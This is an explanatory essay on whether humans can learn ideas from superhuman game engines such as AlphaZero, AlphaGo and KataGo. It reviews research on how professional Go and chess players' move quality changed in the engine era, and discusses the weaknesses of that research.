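# Teaching People What Superhuman Game-Playing and Scientific AI Has Discovered

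## What does it mean to learn a concept from a machine that outperforms every human?

Computer programs play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any person, and in some branches of science and medicine AI systems now match or beat specialists at predicting results. Some of the strongest game programs learned by playing against themselves, starting from little more than the rules, and may have picked up knowledge that no person has. Researchers have begun to ask whether people can learn this knowledge from the programs. Board games are a good place to start because the rules are fixed, records of human play go back centuries and players already agree on how to measure skill.

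In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. According to *Learning to Play*, Plaat's (2026) textbook on game-playing programs, experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away. Nobody expects people to catch up. The developers of the free chess program Stockfish describe version 18 as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and version 19 is stronger still.

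### How an engine chooses a move

An engine is a program that plays a board game, and the engines discussed here are all stronger than any human. In the classic design, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, one part looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the other scores each position reached. In Deep Blue and its successors, strong players and programmers decided how much a safe king or a well-placed pawn added to the score, and the machine applied their judgement to millions of positions.

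AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, replaced the human scoring rules with a policy-value network, a neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) defines it as (p, v) = f(s). Here s is the position, p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is the expected result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. The network computes both p and v without looking ahead.

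AlphaZero looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which treats possible moves and replies as the branches of a tree. Before each move, it runs many short simulations that start from the current position and follow a path down the tree. At each fork, the program picks the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the network initially gave the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore favors moves with a high P early on, then tries them less if they lead to bad positions. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. In match play, AlphaZero then makes the move that the search tried most often.

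The network starts out with random settings and improves through self-play, which means that the program learns by playing against itself, without human games. Tree search chooses the moves for both sides. After the game, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce an error term:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first part is the gap between the predicted result v and the actual result z. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities p get closer to π, the probabilities the search produced by looking ahead. The last keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better targets for the next round. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialised chips.

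In this loop, the network learns to guess immediately what the search took longer to find. Some of what begins as calculation therefore becomes recognition, which people are good at.

### Measuring strength

Chess players, and most people who build engines, measure strength with the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the average score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If one player stands D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

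E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In December 2026, Magnus Carlsen led the human list with 2804 points, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura each 12 points behind, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). For a 12-point gap, the Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.933), or about 0.517 per game, so Carlsen should score just under 52 points in a hundred games against either of them. A 200-point gap would give an expected score of 0.76 per game.

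A chess rating measures a player's strength only relative to the group of players whose games produced it. Engines almost never play rated games against people, so an engine's 3,800 can't be compared directly with a grandmaster's 2,800. Stefan Pohl, who tests chess engines and publishes a ranking, calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, to stop readers from comparing them with human ratings.

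### Three sources of superhuman strength

An engine can outplay people because it calculates faster, because it applies known ideas in new ways, or because it uses ideas that no person has. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the main attempt so far to teach an engine's ideas to top players, draws these distinctions at the start. It sets calculation aside and counts the other two as superhuman knowledge.

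No lesson can give a person a chess engine's speed. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a human grandmaster looks at hundreds of moves before deciding, while a conventional chess engine looks at tens of millions. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second. If engines won only because of this speed, a student could copy their moves, but there would be nothing to teach.

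Tests of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, a direct forerunner of AlphaZero, give a rough idea of how much of its strength comes from speed. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the program reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it simply played the move its network ranked highest. On the same scale, the first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015, rated 3,144 with search. AlphaGo Zero's network alone was therefore almost as strong as that whole program, but most of the gap between a strong professional and AlphaGo Zero depended on looking ahead.

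Students can't match a machine's search speed, which is somewhat discouraging, but the quality of a search also depends on which positions it examines. AlphaZero examined about 60 thousand chess positions a second, against roughly 60 million for the Stockfish of the day, and it won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match is not an exact comparison of knowledge and speed. Still, to win while examining a thousandth as many positions a second, AlphaZero had to pick the right ones, and a coach might teach people how to do that.

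Calculation and ideas have since become harder to separate as sources of strong moves. Stockfish now also scores positions with a neural network, which its developers trained on evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Nobody can tell from a brilliant move alone whether it came from deep calculation or an idea.

Some of the evidence that the ideas exist comes from Go. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals had worked out over generations, but it eventually tended to play previously unknown variations instead. It mastered the "ladder", a chain of captures that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although this is among the first things human beginners learn. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted professionals' moves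 better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day of training. The researchers took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be playing a different kind of Go from people, not just playing human Go more accurately.

### What humans know and what machines know

Schut and colleagues picture human knowledge (H) and machine knowledge (M) as two overlapping circles. Here, "knowledge" means any concept or skill that improves the results of the human or machine that has it. The overlap, M∩H, contains what both know, and H−M contains what only humans know. M−H contains machine-unique knowledge, which a machine has learned but no human yet has. The research aims to teach people this knowledge.

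In chess, the overlap between human and machine concepts is large. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players use, such as whether a king is in check or which side has the more valuable pieces. They could recover many of them, at least partly, from weighted sums of the numbers that the network's layers produce, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. For one human-made measure, Stockfish's score for threats, the fit improved during training and then got worse as AlphaZero grew stronger. AlphaZero may have developed a better notion of a threat, or it may equally have kept the old one in a form that weighted sums can't recover.

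Humans also have some knowledge that the machine lacks, though this is easy to forget. A tournament player may aim for a messy position because the opponent is tired or short of time. AlphaZero trained only against itself, so it had no reason to learn to exploit fatigue or time pressure.

The usual example of knowledge that only a machine has is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Hassabis (2026), who co-founded DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Schut and colleagues use the same example. The move shows that AlphaGo found something people had missed, but it does not show that there is an idea behind the move that would help anyone in another game.

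The picture also makes the boundary of H look more definite than it is. The boundary moves whenever someone learns something, and a plan can lie outside H even if it only combines familiar ideas from the overlap, as long as no player would think of combining them that way. Schut and colleagues reasonably count such combinations as machine-unique, so "new knowledge" in their sense need not look exotic. They chose chess partly because centuries of recorded play give a fair estimate of what H contains.

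### What counts as a concept

They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". Knowledge has to be useful, meaning that someone can solve a task with it, and a unit has to be minimal, with everything irrelevant removed. Their everyday example is a beak. A child who has grasped what a beak is can pick one out on an unfamiliar bird without needing to remember the sparrow from the lesson.

We can therefore test whether something is a concept by teaching it to a person or program that lacks it and seeing whether the learner does better on new cases. Philosophers would want more from a definition, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that others exist, but theirs has the great merit that a learner can fail the test. It also doesn't require a concept to have a name or a description in words, though many people would expect one. Any description has to use existing words, so even a new idea will sound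 familiar.

A position from their study shows how much the difference can matter. White's queen and rooks are attacking an exposed black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing the pawn on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

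Memorising the move would rarely help a student, because chess positions after the opening almost never come up again.

Or the student could learn a rule of thumb, perhaps that a stalled attack is a cue to attack on the other side of the board. Players have drawn rules like this from AlphaZero's games by hand. An earlier version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) mentions AlphaZero's tendency to push the pawns near the edges of the board. A rule of thumb applies to more positions than a single move does, but a player who knows only the rule won't know when to break it.

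An explanation also gives the reasons why the retreat works and the capture fails. But it can be correct and still apply only to this position, and people can repeat it without being able to act on it. Schut and colleagues describe the idea behind the retreat as, roughly, manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify. Few players would find the next such move from the label alone.

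Someone who has the concept will find the corresponding plan in a new position, where the pieces are placed differently and the right move has changed, though they may be unable to explain how they found it. In practice the four overlap, and a good explanation is often the quickest way to a concept. But a student who plays the queen back to c1 in the position from the lesson could have any of them, and the only way to find out which is to test the student on unfamiliar positions.

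The same distinctions apply outside games. A doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis of one patient has learned about that patient. If the doctor could learn to recognize what the system detects, the next patient would benefit too, even in a clinic without the system. Schut and colleagues gave this hope as a motive for their work in the 2023 version of their paper.

AI safety researchers also have a reason to care whether people can learn these concepts, because one possible safeguard against harmful AI plans is a legibility requirement, a rule that people may use an AI's plan only if they can understand it. When the rule bars the best plan, people lose value by using a worse one that they understand. A reviewer who did not understand the queen's retreat would have to settle for the capture on h5, and White would lose its advantage. A reviewer who had learned the concept could approve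 the retreat, so better-informed reviewers might reduce such losses while the rule stays as strict as before.

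## Did professional Go players get better after AlphaGo?

Professional Go players did get better after AlphaGo, mostly in the early part of the game, though it is harder to say why. They watched AlphaGo win in March 2016, and by the end of 2017 they could run similar programs at home. Nobody set out to teach them what AlphaGo had learned, so their games from before and after are a good test of whether experts learn anything from a stronger machine on their own.

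### The match and the programs that followed

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Lee Sedol had only played people before his match against AlphaGo. In *8 years later*, he remembers thinking the match was a casual experiment and expecting to win it easily.

In the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players are taught to play at that stage. Some players suspected the operator had made a mistake, according to a first-hand account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). The famous move may not have decided the game. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) used the engine KataGo to evaluate each move and found that the largest single swing towards AlphaGo came at move 50.

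DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but professionals could study its games, including 50 against itself that DeepMind published in May 2017, and debate the purpose of its moves. They also got strong programs of their own that year. A February update gave the program Leela a learning method like AlphaGo's, and Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, followed on 25 October. By early 2026, professionals were training daily with programs such as KataGo, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*.

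### Seven decades of moves

The longest view comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), who analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Their paper has the title *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. For each move, they used KataGo to simulate 10,000 ways the game might go and to estimate the chance of winning after the professional's move and after KataGo's own first choice. Their Decision Quality Index (DQI) is

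DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo's choice would have given White a 52 per cent chance and White's actual move gives 49, the move scores 97. They graded only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found most of the learning there.

They then estimated how much each year raised or lowered the quality of a given player's moves. They were surprised that professionals' early moves barely improved from 1950 to 2016 by this measure, since players study full time and can read the games of everyone who came before. After 2016 and 2017, move quality rose steeply.

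The graph shows that the average move improved, but not how the improvement was spread among players. The essayist Henrik Karlsson first wrote that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest players of the years before AI, then corrected the claim after a reader pointed out that the band around the line shows uncertainty about the average.

Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database. The game's Novelty Index is 60 minus that move's number, so earlier novelty scores higher, and a game with its first new sequence at move 10 scores 50. The index should fall over the decades, because every new game adds to the stock of known sequences and makes it harder to be original early. It did fall until superhuman programs arrived, and then it rose sharply.

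### Did novelty cause the improvement?

To connect the two trends, Shin and colleagues ran a regression, a statistical estimate of how several factors each go with move quality. It allowed for differences between players and between move numbers. Leaving out those adjustments, the result is

DQI = 0.598 A − 0.608 N + 0.515 (A × N)

A is 1 for moves after the arrival of superhuman AI and 0 for earlier ones. N is 1 for a game's novel move and 0 for any other move. Adding up the terms gives four averages, here in percentage points of winning chance, with other moves before AI set to zero:

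| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |
| Novel minus other | −0.608 | −0.093 | +0.515 |

Before AI, players' novel moves were about 0.6 of a point worse than their other moves. Afterwards the gap was less than a tenth of a point, as novel moves improved nearly twice as much as the rest. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that, after the AI victories, novel moves contributed more to decision quality than known ones. That is true of how much the moves improved, but not of how good they were, since novel moves were still slightly worse.

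The title's claim that AI improves decisions "by increasing novelty" is stronger than these numbers support. The study counts only the first novel move in each game as novel, which is one of the 60 moves it includes. The extra 0.515 points on that move therefore add less than 0.01 to the average per move, which rose by about 0.6, so almost all of the gain came from the other moves.

Most of the moves in the table's top row also came in positions that the players had never seen, because in 99 per cent of games the sequence was already new by move 21. Leaving known sequences early may have led to better play later, but the regression can't detect this. It is at least as plausible that knowledge came first. A player who has learned from an engine that a traditional opening is bad will abandon it sooner and choose a better replacement, which raises both indices. Shin and colleagues list the causal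 chain from AI to novelty to quality as a question for future research. They also tested whether players had simply memorised engine moves, and concluded that this couldn't explain the whole rise.

### Where the gain lies, and who made it

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked more closely at the years around the change. They used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Players may not consult an engine during a professional game, so any improvement has to come from what they learned beforehand.

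Before Leela's February 2017 update, the average move left a player 2.47 percentage points worse off than the engine's best move would have. Afterwards the loss was on average 0.756 points smaller, a drop of about 31 per cent, but the improvement came gradually. Measured against the earlier trend, the estimated gain was only about 0.15 points in the spring of 2017 and reached 1.3 by the end of 2019. Players seem to have needed years of study to learn from the programs. The number of big errors in the opening, moves that lost ten points or more, also fell by about a third.

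The gain was largest in the opening and shrank as the researchers included later moves. For example, younger players improved by an average of 0.203 points per move more than older players over moves 1 to 30, but by only 0.050 more over moves 1 to 180. The second average includes the first 30 moves, so if every game lasted 180 moves, the younger players' extra improvement over moves 31 to 180 would be about 0.02 points per move, a tenth of what it was in the opening.

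Choi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty. With few stones on the board, players have more possible moves to judge and so more to learn, while later positions are easier to evaluate. But professionals lose the most ground to engines in the middle game, so they had plenty left to learn there too. Cerioli and colleagues, who counted a move as an error if it gave up more than three points of territory, found that recent professionals make almost no errors in the first 40 moves of close games, then err on roughly 5 to 10 per cent of moves between 80 and 150. A simpler explanation is that openings are similar from game to game, so players can study them in advance and reuse what they learn, while middle-game positions rarely recur.

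Younger players improved more than older ones. Choi and colleagues split the players at 27, the median age when Leela's update came out. The two groups had followed similar trends before the update, but afterwards the younger group improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more per move, depending on the statistical controls. When the researchers used three age groups instead, the youngest improved most and the oldest least. Choi and colleagues suggest that younger players trust algorithms more and are better at using them. This is plausible, but they had no records of who trained with an engine or for how long.

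Players' skill level made less difference to how much they improved. The best tenth of players cut their average loss by up to 44.8 per cent, and the weakest fifth by up to 49.3 per cent. Even the best players had a lot to gain, despite centuries of accumulated theory, and the weaker players caught up with them only a little.

### Seeing the moves and seeing the analysis

Professionals could study AlphaGo's moves for a year and a half before Leela Zero came out. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this delay to examine what kind of information helped them. They collected 1.3 million moves played by South Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020, and measured how far each fell short of Leela Zero's choice. The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo beat Lee. It began to shrink after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first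 50 moves (roughly the first 100 moves of a game).

South Korea's military service provides a comparison group. Male citizens serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and professionals confined to a base have little time to study and no computer powerful enough to run a Go engine. Players who were serving when the engines came out showed no comparable improvement.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier version of the study, measures this contrast. Shin, Kim and Kim subtracted the change among players in military service from the change among those with access to AI. Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release, the difference was −0.076 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. After the release it was −0.278, a statistically significant difference, meaning that the players with access had closed more of the gap. Military service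 itself might have harmed people's play, so the researchers also looked at players who served in 2015, before any of these programs existed, and found no significant effect.

They concluded that professionals learned from seeing the AI's "reasoning processes", after AlphaGo's moves alone had taught them little. The word "reasoning" could mislead, because the software didn't explain why a move was good. Lizzie, a tool that players used with Leela Zero, showed several candidate moves, each with an estimated chance of winning and the sequence the program expected to follow. Players could also try a different move and see how the program would exploit it.

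The evidence for the contrast is also weaker than it looks. The first estimate has a standard error of 0.133, so the true effect of AlphaGo's moves could plausibly lie between −0.34 and +0.18. That range includes −0.278, the effect found after Leela Zero. Players also had more time to learn in the later period, and for the last eight months of the earlier period they already had the updated Leela. The military comparison is good evidence that access to AI programs improved play, but much weaker evidence about which feature of the programs caused the improvement.

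Karlsson proposes nearly the opposite explanation. He noticed that Go players online mostly use Lizzie to find the moves where their winning chances suddenly drop, and pay little attention to the rest. In his view, open-source programs helped because they gave players a huge number of examples of strong play, and players absorbed the patterns without reasoning about them. A strong amateur replied that casual players are a poor guide to professionals, who often study the variations in depth. The amateur added that the two explanations are compatible, because someone who keeps using the program to check what happens after a different reply is also collecting well-chosen examples.

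Choi and colleagues quote Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, whose remarks fit both accounts. He described studying the program's suggested moves and reviewing other positions. He also checked his games for sudden drops in his estimated chance of winning, counting a fall from 60 to 40 per cent as an error and one from 80 to 20 as a critical mistake. Players got both the examples and the chance to ask questions on the day Leela Zero was released, so comparing play before and after that date can't separate the two accounts.

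### Could something else explain the rise?

A change in the pool of players is the easiest alternative explanation to dismiss. Replacing weaker veterans with stronger young players would have raised the average without anyone learning anything. But all three research groups controlled for fixed differences between players, so in effect they compared players with their own earlier selves.

Other changes in training are harder to exclude. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program well below professional level, which suggests that practice against a weaker program was not enough. They also found larger gains in China and South Korea than in Japan, where AlphaGo attracted far less interest. Together with the military comparison, this makes it hard to believe that the timing was a coincidence. But they acknowledge that AI influenced every group of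 players to some extent. The defeat itself may also have made players work harder. Lee said afterwards, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

The style of professional play had also begun to shift before 2016. Cerioli and colleagues measured what they call strategic tension, or how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. They used KataGo to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, then repeatedly added a random stone and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas were affected together. They built a network from these links and measured tension as its largest eigenvalue, which grows as the links get stronger. In professional games, tension stayed fairly level from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before.

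The early start coincides with the first Go programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, though the date is approximate because each four-year period contains only about 150 games. Among players from beginner to expert level, tension falls as skill rises, so it measures style and is a poor guide to strength. The early start therefore doesn't contradict the flat line that Shin and colleagues drew up to 2016, but it does show that play was already changing before AlphaGo.

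The most serious doubt arises because all the measures of move quality rely on an engine and cover a period when players were training with engines. If KataGo and Leela Zero share a mistaken preference for some kind of move, players who picked it up would get higher marks without playing any better. Cerioli and colleagues raise a version of this worry about their own error counts, noting that KataGo may favour programs that share its design and that certain arrangements of stones can cause neural networks to misjudge positions. Agreement between KataGo and Leela Zero is only partly reassuring, because both combine a neural network with tree search as AlphaGo did.

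Game results offer a measure of improvement that doesn't depend on an engine's ratings. In the South Korean data, winners' moves fell 3.43 points short of Leela Zero's choice on average and losers' moves 3.88, so the engine's ratings are loosely related to who wins. The younger players, who improved most by those ratings, also began to win more. Their share of wins against older opponents rose from 53.1 per cent in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5 per cent in the next three years. After accounting for differences between players, Choi and colleagues estimate the increase in the chance of winning at 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves statistically account for about a fifth of that.

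Games between people, and the ratings based on them, can only show that some players improved relative to others, because one player's win is always another's loss. If all professionals improved together, their tournament results would look much the same as before. The improvement would show only against an outside opponent, such as KataGo in the 2026 match.

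## Have chess players become more accurate in the engine era?

Chess players' moves are closer to an engine's first choice than they were a few generations ago. But this progress began long before engines, and the best players have improved only a little since the 1990s. In chess, as in Go, game results are a poor measure of accuracy. The average rating at the Chess Olympiad, a tournament for national teams, has hardly changed, according to *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning*.

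### Measuring accuracy

Researchers therefore grade the moves themselves, usually by average loss. An engine evaluates a position in pawns, so +1.00 means that White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. The loss is the difference between the evaluation after the engine's best move and the evaluation after the player's move. In an example from *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), Black captures on b2 with the queen, and the engine then gives White an advantage of 1.14. Its own choice for Black would have held White to 0.95, so the capture costs

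1.14 − 0.95 = 0.19 pawns

or 19 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). If Black's next nine moves all agree with the engine, the average loss over the ten moves is 1.9 centipawns. The match rate, the share of moves that are the engine's first choice, is 90 per cent.

Both measures have faults. The match rate treats a tiny inaccuracy the same as a lost queen. Average loss gives a pawn the same weight in every position, but Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) explain in *Computers and chess masters* that an error worth two pawns is a disaster in a level position and makes almost no difference in one that is already won. They also calculated how much each move lowered the chance of winning, as the Go researchers did.

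Researchers can also convert move quality into a rating. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, fitted a statistical model to the moves that players at each level choose, given the engine's evaluation of the alternatives. The results corresponded smoothly to Elo ratings, so researchers can use the model to estimate a rating from a set of moves, regardless of who won the games. Moves also provide more data than results do. A professional who plays 50 games in a year produces only 50 results but, by Regan's (2012) estimate, about 1,500 important decisions.

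### Comparing players from different eras

In *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions* (2006), Guid and Bratko used the engine Crafty to grade more than 37,000 positions from the championship games of 14 world champions. José Raúl Capablanca, who held the title from 1921 to 1927, had the lowest average loss per move. Taken at face value, this would mean elite chess has barely improved in a century.

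But average loss depends on how difficult the positions are. Capablanca was famous for steering games into clear positions, where there is less to get wrong. Guid and Bratko tried to correct for such differences in style. Any such correction needs a measure of difficulty, and choosing one is hard. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* uses the time an engine needs to search 21 moves deep, but positions that take an engine longer to search aren't always harder for people.

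Crafty was also weaker than some of the champions. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis doubted that a version looking only 12 plies ahead, or six moves by each side, could judge them. Guid and Bratko had anticipated doubts about Crafty's strength in ChessBase's *Computers choose*. They argued that the evaluations only need to be accurate on average, because small errors cancel out over thousands of positions.

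That is true of random errors, but not of an engine's consistent preference for some kind of move. Such a preference is as much a concern here as it is with KataGo's grades in Go. According to *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, average loss strictly speaking measures how far a player's moves are from the chosen engine's, not the player's errors. This matters more for recent games, because only recent players have studied with engines much like the ones that grade them.

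### More than a century of games

Larger studies have found steady progress. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* describes a study in which Alliot evaluated 26,000 games by world champions and estimated how often each champion went wrong, and by how much, in each kind of position. Alliot then used these estimates to predict matches between the champions in their best years, and Magnus Carlsen came first and Bobby Fischer third. The method also predicted the results of real matches better than Elo ratings did, which is some evidence that it measures playing strength and not just similarity to an engine.

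*Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) covers the longest period. It compares an engine's choices with more than 1.6 million moves played by world champions and their opponents in over 24,000 games between 1890 and 2014. Performance rose steadily through the twentieth century, then faster from the mid-1990s. But the sample is built around world champions, so the results for any decade depend heavily on a few players and their opponents.

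Bilalić and colleagues studied a wider group over a shorter period. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they took the world's 20 highest-rated players, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65, and used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents. The best players' match rate rose by only about 2 per cent from the mid-1990s to 2010, whereas Strittmatter and colleagues had found a rise of more than 8 per cent among the champions and their opponents. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to elite chess as a whole, because it doesn't depend on who held the title.

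Regan and Haworth's inferred ratings are consistent with a modest improvement in accuracy. They found little or no rating inflation, meaning that a given Elo rating corresponded to about the same quality of moves over the years. The top rating rose from 2720 in 1985 to 2872 in 2013, so if the scale held steady, the best player of 2013 was making better moves than the best player of 1985.

### Better preparation or better play?

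Professional players often start a game with moves they worked out at home. They look up an opponent's past games, choose an opening that the opponent is likely to allow, and leave an engine running on the critical positions. Then they memorise the results. Carlsen, quoted in *Diversifying AI* (2023), describes modern preparation as a search for ideas that other players' engines miss or find only after a deep search. The grandmaster Anish Giri gives a similar reason why top players rent powerful computers online instead of relying on free analysis.

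Stopping an engine's search too early during preparation can lose a player the game. In the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik played a prepared line that his engine had evaluated as winning for him. A deeper search would have shown that Peter Leko's attack led to checkmate, and Leko won.

Memorised moves make accuracy figures hard to interpret. Suppose a player in a 40-move game remembers ten perfect moves and then loses an average of 20 centipawns per move over the next 30. The average loss for the game is 15 centipawns per move. If the same player memorises 20 perfect moves and plays no better afterwards, the average falls to 10 without any improvement in the moves they work out themselves.

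Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of every game to deal with this. In the example, however, the averages from move 11 onwards would still differ by a third, at 20 and 13.3. The filter only works if preparation ends by move ten, and top players often prepare well beyond that. Some professional games end while both players are still playing from memory. The best players also made fewer mistakes per 100 moves, but memorised moves dilute those counts in the same way. Grading each game from its first new move would be better, although even that move could have been prepared.

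Preparation may also improve later decisions, since a player who needs only five minutes for the first 20 moves has more time for the rest. But the opponent gets the same help, and Regan (2023) writes in *Should These Quantities Be Linear* that players now need more computer analysis of openings "just to stay in place".

Draws also make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. *Game Intelligence* (2023), a study of more than a billion moves, notes that elite players all know the engine's main recommendations in common openings, and that these often lead to a draw. Two players who repeat a known drawing line will both get nearly perfect scores. A player who needs to win may sensibly choose a slightly worse move that the opponent won't have studied, and will get a lower accuracy score as a result.

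Chess960 avoids some of these problems by shuffling the pieces on each side's back row into one of 960 starting positions, which makes memorised openings of little use. If players were far less accurate in the first 15 moves of Chess960 than in those of standard chess, but about as accurate later on, preparation would probably explain the difference. The long-run studies cover only standard chess. Even a careful comparison would overstate the role of memorised moves, because an unfamiliar starting position also deprives players of general knowledge, such as where the pieces usually belong.

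### Practising against the first chess computers

The best evidence that computers themselves made people better at chess comes from machines that were mostly weaker than grandmasters. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this gap to compare about 20,000 players in the two regions, using data from more than 500,000 tournament games played from 1970 to 2000.

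Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points on average. By the Elo formula, a player with an 11-point advantage expects to score 51.6 points in 100 games, compared with 50 in an even match. Western and Soviet players had followed similar trends before 1977 and did again once both groups had computers, so general differences between the regions probably don't explain the gain. Gaessler and Piezunka knew where players lived but not who owned a computer, and those who trained with one probably gained more.

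Ratings improved more clearly than accuracy did. Average loss fell by 0.36 centipawns per move, too little to distinguish from chance, but it fell by a statistically significant 0.71 in games with the white pieces. Early computers always opened the same way with White, so people practising against them tended to play White themselves. If practice caused the improvement, it should therefore be larger with White. However, the difference in improvement between White and Black could still be due to chance.

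The players who gained were weaker than the best machine then on sale, and the gains were smaller in countries with more chess events per player. The computers seem to have helped mainly as practice opponents for people who had too few. Practising against a computer is very different from learning an idea that no human has, but the gains suggest that a machine can be useful without explaining anything.

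Players who trained against computers apparently got slightly less practice at punishing human mistakes, because the computers didn't make the careless errors that tired people make. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 29.6 percentage points for players with access to computers, compared with 32.4 for players without access. The players with access still won more often overall, so they had apparently learned to play better chess.

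### How much of the trend is due to engines?

Engines can't explain any of the progress before 1977, and most of the period that Strittmatter and colleagues studied falls before then. Fischer, third in Alliot's ranking, won the world title in 1972 without a useful engine to train with.

Engines probably explain part of the improvement in accuracy from the late 1990s to the early 2010s, but nobody has been able to say how large a part. Bilalić and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between the strength of the best available engine and the accuracy of the top 20 players, but any two things that rise over the same 37 years will correlate. The internet and large game databases arrived at about the same time as strong engines and also gave players far more to study.

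The best players began to improve in the mid to late 1990s, which is also a little early for engines to be the cause. The best engine on sale reached 2712 on a Swedish rating list only in 2002. Engine and human ratings aren't strictly comparable, so the dates are rough. But if Gaessler and Piezunka are right that a computer has to be stronger than its user to help, databases and the internet are more likely to have started the rise.

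The evidence that engines improved play is stronger for young players. The top juniors' accuracy jumped in about 1999, the only sudden improvement that Bilalić and colleagues found in the 1990s. These juniors were rated roughly 200 points below the world's best players, so they could already learn from programs that were little use to a champion. The record for the youngest grandmaster also fell, from 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months by 2002. Strittmatter and colleagues found that peak performance had shifted towards younger ages, and that the shift followed players' birth years more than the calendar year. We would expect this pattern if growing up with computers mattered more than buying one as an adult, though the researchers describe the link to digital training only as a possibility.

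### Did players adopt AlphaZero's ideas?

DeepMind published ten of AlphaZero's chess games in December 2017 and another 200 a year later. *Diversifying AI* cites González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta (2022) as finding that professionals changed their style of play after the games came out. In 2019, Carlsen called AlphaZero a "hero" and said he had become a very different player. He began to give up material more often for long-term activity. Between July 2018 and October 2020, he played 125 elite games without a loss, winning 42 and drawing 83.

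None of this has measurably improved players' accuracy. Carlsen's moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his best but fell short of his peak in 2012 and 2013. Bilalic and Vaci's early analysis of 2.8 million moves, *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, linked neural-network engines to a substantial improvement among top players, but the larger study found no such effect. Top players' accuracy even dropped in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because games were faster and play moved online during the pandemic.

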